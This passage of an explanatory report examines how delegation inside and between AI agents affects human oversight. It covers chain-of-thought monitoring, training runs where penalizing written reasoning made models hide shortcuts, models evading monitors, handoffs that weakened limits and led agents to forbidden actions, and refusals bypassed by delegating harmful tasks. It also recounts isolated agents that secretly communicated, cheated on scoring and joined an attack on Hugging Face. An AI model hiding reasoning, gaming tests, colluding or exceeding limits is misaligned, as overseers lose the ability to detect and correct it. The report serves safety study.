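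If the agent can judge a result but can't tell whether a better one exists, it can set a minimum standard. The subprocess may still hold back better options, but the agent will reject anything below that standard. This protects the agent only against harms it checks for. For example, a house-builder that checks only the strength and price of a staircase will accept one that leaves no room for bedrooms.

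The hardest subprocesses to check are those that supply the judgement itself, such as a network that evaluates positions, and those that keep acting after the check. Comparing their past outputs with what happened later can show that they are accurate on average, but it can't rule out rare errors or a mesa-optimizer that behaves well until the situation changes. To rule those out, the agent needs a proof or a way to inspect how the subprocess works.

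An agent that can't check a process's work can sometimes ask for a different kind of output. A chess program whose evaluation function may be wrong can search for a forced mate instead of using the function's score, and an agent that distrusts a planner can ask for a complete plan and carry it out itself instead of letting the planner act. But most chess positions have no short forced mate, and a complete plan is of little use when the agent must respond to events it can't foresee. In those cases the agent has to rely on judgement it can't fully check.

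## What delegation inside AI systems means for human oversight

People who oversee an AI system are in a similar position to an agent that checks its own parts. They can see the instructions the system received, the text it writes and the actions it takes. But most of its thinking happens inside a learned network that nobody can fully read, and some may happen in other agents it has delegated to. How much overseers can learn from what they see depends on how much of the important reasoning has to pass through it.

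### Why long reasoning has to appear in writing

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that on hard enough problems, reasoning models have to write out their steps in what researchers call a chain of thought. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers from bottom to top and then produce the next token. A layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, but results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only when the model writes a token and reads it back in at the bottom.

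Suppose each layer can do one step of a calculation where each step needs the previous result. A model with 100 layers can then take 100 steps per token. A calculation of 1,000 steps takes at least ten passes through the layers, so the model has to write at least nine tokens to carry results from one pass to the next. Because computation per token is limited, the model has to do its longest reasoning through text that people can see. Models first learn from human text, so they usually write this reasoning in language that people can follow.

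Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to write out its reasoning and its tendency to do so. A model may write out its reasoning on an easy problem because it learned to, and further training could remove that habit. They think the most serious misbehaviour, such as sabotage that involves planning and avoiding detection, probably needs long reasoning, but they call this an open question.

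Even when a model has to write, it may not have to write anything incriminating. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a blog post about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, illustrates this with a person plotting a revolution who knows the secret police will read their notebook, but can still use it for harmless notes, such as train times.

Reading models' reasoning has caught a good deal of misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, describes using GPT-4o to read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, during programming tasks. GPT-4o could detect when o3-mini was cheating, and reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

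### Whether the writing reflects the computation

Researchers often test this by giving a model a question along with a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

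How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Models also give misleading reasons when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. If it gives a different plausible argument each time, something other than those arguments probably led to the answers. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

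These results are weaker evidence against monitoring than they seem. Korbak and colleagues point out that such tests typically use simple questions and don't distinguish a model's need to write out its reasoning from its tendency to do so. A model that can use a hint within a single pass doesn't need to write it down. An overseer also needs to see only enough of the computation to notice trouble. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures only whether a reader can follow the text and whether the text covers the reasoning behind the answer.

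Some reasoning fails the first of these tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a model's reasoning from late in its training. In some scenarios the text was so convoluted that the researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being evaluated.

### When training acts on the text that overseers read

An accident at Google shows how training can make a model's reasoning look better while its behaviour gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

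Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not used for any product, that penalized the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell, but features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. An overseer who counted only mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the first run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

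Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. The exposure alone doesn't show that these models learned to leave things out of their chains of thought.

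Developers also have a reason to train on the reasoning deliberately. *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding the monitor's verdict to the reward produced more capable and better aligned agents when the training pressure was light. Korbak and colleagues accept that a large gain in alignment might justify a small loss of readability. But the model can then learn to write reasoning that doesn't trigger the monitor, just as a subprocess can learn to avoid setting off an alarm. The reasoning therefore becomes less reliable evidence for an overseer as training relies on it more to correct the model.

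### Reasoning that never becomes text

If a model must reason in writing to do dangerous tasks, an overseer can monitor that reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for tests of what models can do without a chain of thought, to establish that they couldn't cause a catastrophe without one.

One measure is how long a person would need for tasks a model solves 50% of the time without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts this at about 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone, though Astra may have seen some of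 the problems in training.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also better at controlling how it writes its reasoning. In OpenAI's results for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model with this skill may also be able to leave out what an overseer is looking for. Cheng notes that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro has even more control, but nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

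When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes did, but they found no sign that it could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text. When the hidden task was a mathematics problem, a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics always detected it. The evasion seems to work mainly on tasks that Astra can do with little written reasoning, which fits the argument from limited depth.

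The cause of the decline is in dispute. Astra uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, which runs some of the model's layers more than once before it writes each token. If a network with 100 layers runs 20 of them five times, it can take 180 steps in a row before writing a token. The method is attractive because it can save computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, reports studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less of it.

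OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater abilities. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, argues that reusing layers does not in itself hide reasoning. It may let a model write fewer steps, but so would making the model larger. *Astra is hard to monitor* counters that the decline is too large for the general trend in abilities to explain.

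Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further. Korbak's 2025 paper had co-authors on both sides of the argument (TNW, 2026), including Pachocki and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now wants an industry standard for readable reasoning. The paper had already listed new architectures as a threat to readability. Developers now have a reason to adopt them, because they need to save computation.

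### What gets lost between agents

When one agent delegates to another, the overseer can read the messages between them, but a message usually contains less than its sender had available. In one example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), an agent sent a subordinate to find economic data on the World Bank's website. The site's rules kept the subordinate out, but it didn't report this, so the first agent kept sending it back. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that knew the name of the field containing each uploaded file but didn't pass it on. Its subordinate wrote a program that looked under other names and so never saw the contract it was supposed to review.

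Errors can also accumulate. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated relays of 20 editing tasks and found that longer relays and longer documents made the damage worse.

Limits on what an agent may do are especially easy to weaken when passed along, because a message can mention a limit without making clear that it is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this with simulated office tasks. In one, a reviewer noted that nobody had approved sending a document outside the company. A second step turned the review into a handoff note for a separate agent, which didn't see the original policy. One note described the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the agent asked to send the document.

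The table shows how often different handoffs weakened or lost a limit that the reviewer had correctly identified, and how often the last agent then chose a forbidden action.

| Handoff | Limit weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Limit copied directly | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25.0% | 0% |
| Normal handoff | 100% | 54.2% |
| Compressed over several steps | 100% | 83.3% |

In the main experiment, notes that left the problem for someone else to resolve weakened the limit in 76.7% of cases and led to forbidden actions in 60.8%. Another form of repeated compression weakened it in 97.2% of cases but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9%.

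Sun and colleagues designed the handoffs to produce particular kinds of distortion and told the last agent not to let mere caveats stop it, so the figures show how the loss happens but not how often it happens in ordinary use. When the researchers restored the full limit to a set of damaged notes, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the last agent to check for authorization cut them to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the notes were still damaged. An overseer who looked only at the final actions would have seen almost nothing wrong, but another agent that received the same notes without that instruction might still have taken the forbidden actions.

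Agents can also become less likely to obey limits within a single long session. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares prohibitions with instructions to do something. One Mistral model obeyed a particular prohibition 73% of the time at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, while it almost always followed its positive instructions. But the same model still obeyed most of its other prohibitions, and Gemma 4 31B obeyed all of them throughout.

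### Whether refusals survive delegation

A model that refuses a harmful request may behave differently when it can pass the request on. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 harmful tasks. In one condition, the model received the task directly. In another, it could write instructions for a second copy of itself, which saw only those instructions.

| Model | Complied fully when alone | Sent harmful instructions | Second copy carried out its instructions in full |
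|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 2.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 30.6% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 65.3% | 77.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 20.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 shows the clearest effect because it usually passed on the harmful request intact. The figures for GPT-5 and Gemini are harder to interpret because these models usually removed the harmful intent before delegating, so some of the instructions the second copy carried out may have been harmless. Ying and colleagues think the removal was often incomplete, and the second copy of GPT-5 did refuse more instructions than the researchers had classed as harmful. A part of a system that receives a narrow piece of a task may also be unable to tell what the piece is for.

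Delegation may not account for the whole difference, because the first copy in the delegation tests was also under pressure to finish, such as a deadline. Kimi's small improvement also amounts to only two of the 49 tasks.

The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Making the agents' actions traceable, for example, reduced DeepSeek's rate of harmful instructions from 65.3% to 6.1%, but with GPT-5 it raised the share of tasks in which the second copy carried out its instructions in full from 36.7% to 53.1%.

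### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Agents may also communicate in ways their designers never intended. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment. The agents found a way to exchange messages and used it to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research later investigated, and Greenblatt (2026) summarizes their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

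The agents' written reasoning was the investigators' best evidence of motive. Agents most often joined to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could deceive or tamper with it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Their behavior looks more like the pursuit of a proxy, a passing score, than a plan against humans. Pursuing that score still led to a serious attack, and the instructions given to each agent separately would not have revealed it.

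In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation*, a reader objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind about 95% of the activity and had to use AI, including a model that had taken part, to read the records. The reader thought the method might be acceptable in this case but would fail if the models really were scheming together.

### What designers can do, and how much computation it takes

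Giving each part a narrow job limits the harm it can do, and it can save computation. Suppose a project has ten stages, each with 5,000 tokens of material. Ten agents that each read only their own stage's material read 50,000 tokens in total, but none of them can see what the project is for or notice that an earlier requirement has disappeared. If each agent read all the material, the total would be 500,000 tokens. As in the house-builder example, a part that understands the whole task saves little work. Narrow jobs also waste some effort. *Lost in Delegation* found that agents repeated earlier queries in slightly different words more often when they delegated.

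Readable interfaces between the parts can require very little extra text. Sun and colleagues' full repair adds four facts to a note: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it and what to do meanwhile. The instruction to stop mattered most. When the repair left it out, the last agent recognized the limit only 40.6% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the full repair. A form with fixed fields would make such omissions easy to spot, but it would protect only the kinds of information its designer thought to include.

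Keeping the reasoning inside a model readable could take far more computing power. If a looped design can match an ordinary one with 50% to 90% less computing power, a developer who rules it out uses between two and ten times as much for the same result. Kokotajlo's proposed standard would extend that burden to the whole industry. *A Concrete Roadmap* mentions the alternative of training a second model to translate opaque reasoning into text. The translator would also need computing power, and someone would have to verify that its translations were accurate.

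Designers can instead train the parts to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for them. Most of the computation then goes into training, so the system can do less checking each time it runs. Well-trained parts can help. When Ying and colleagues gave the second copy access to tools, Claude's copy made no malicious tool calls, while DeepSeek's made them in 65.3% of tasks. But this is evidence about refusing harmful instructions, which is only part of what corrigibility requires. A part must also distinguish the people it should defer to from the agent giving it orders, because a part that deferred to every instruction would obey an orchestrator that had gone wrong.

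It is also hard to confirm that the training worked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the main way to prevent misbehaviour, and reports that Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's evidence comes from reading Astra's reasoning, which now reveals less. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitors no longer detect.

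The remaining option is to limit delegation, for instance by capping the number of levels or the authority that an agent can pass on. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats every agent in a delegation chain as a possible point of attack, because each holds some authority and may read untrusted material. Shorter chains are also more likely to preserve the original requirements. If each handoff has a 95% chance of keeping a requirement intact, the requirement has an 86% chance of surviving three handoffs and a 60% chance of surviving ten.

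Without delegation, though, a single agent that did all ten stages of the project and reread the earlier material at each one would read 275,000 tokens, over five times as many as the ten narrow agents. The limits also need enforcement, since OpenAI's agents began to communicate even though they were in separate environments. OpenAI now monitors every use of tools by Astra outside the company, which it says has a "significant compute cost".
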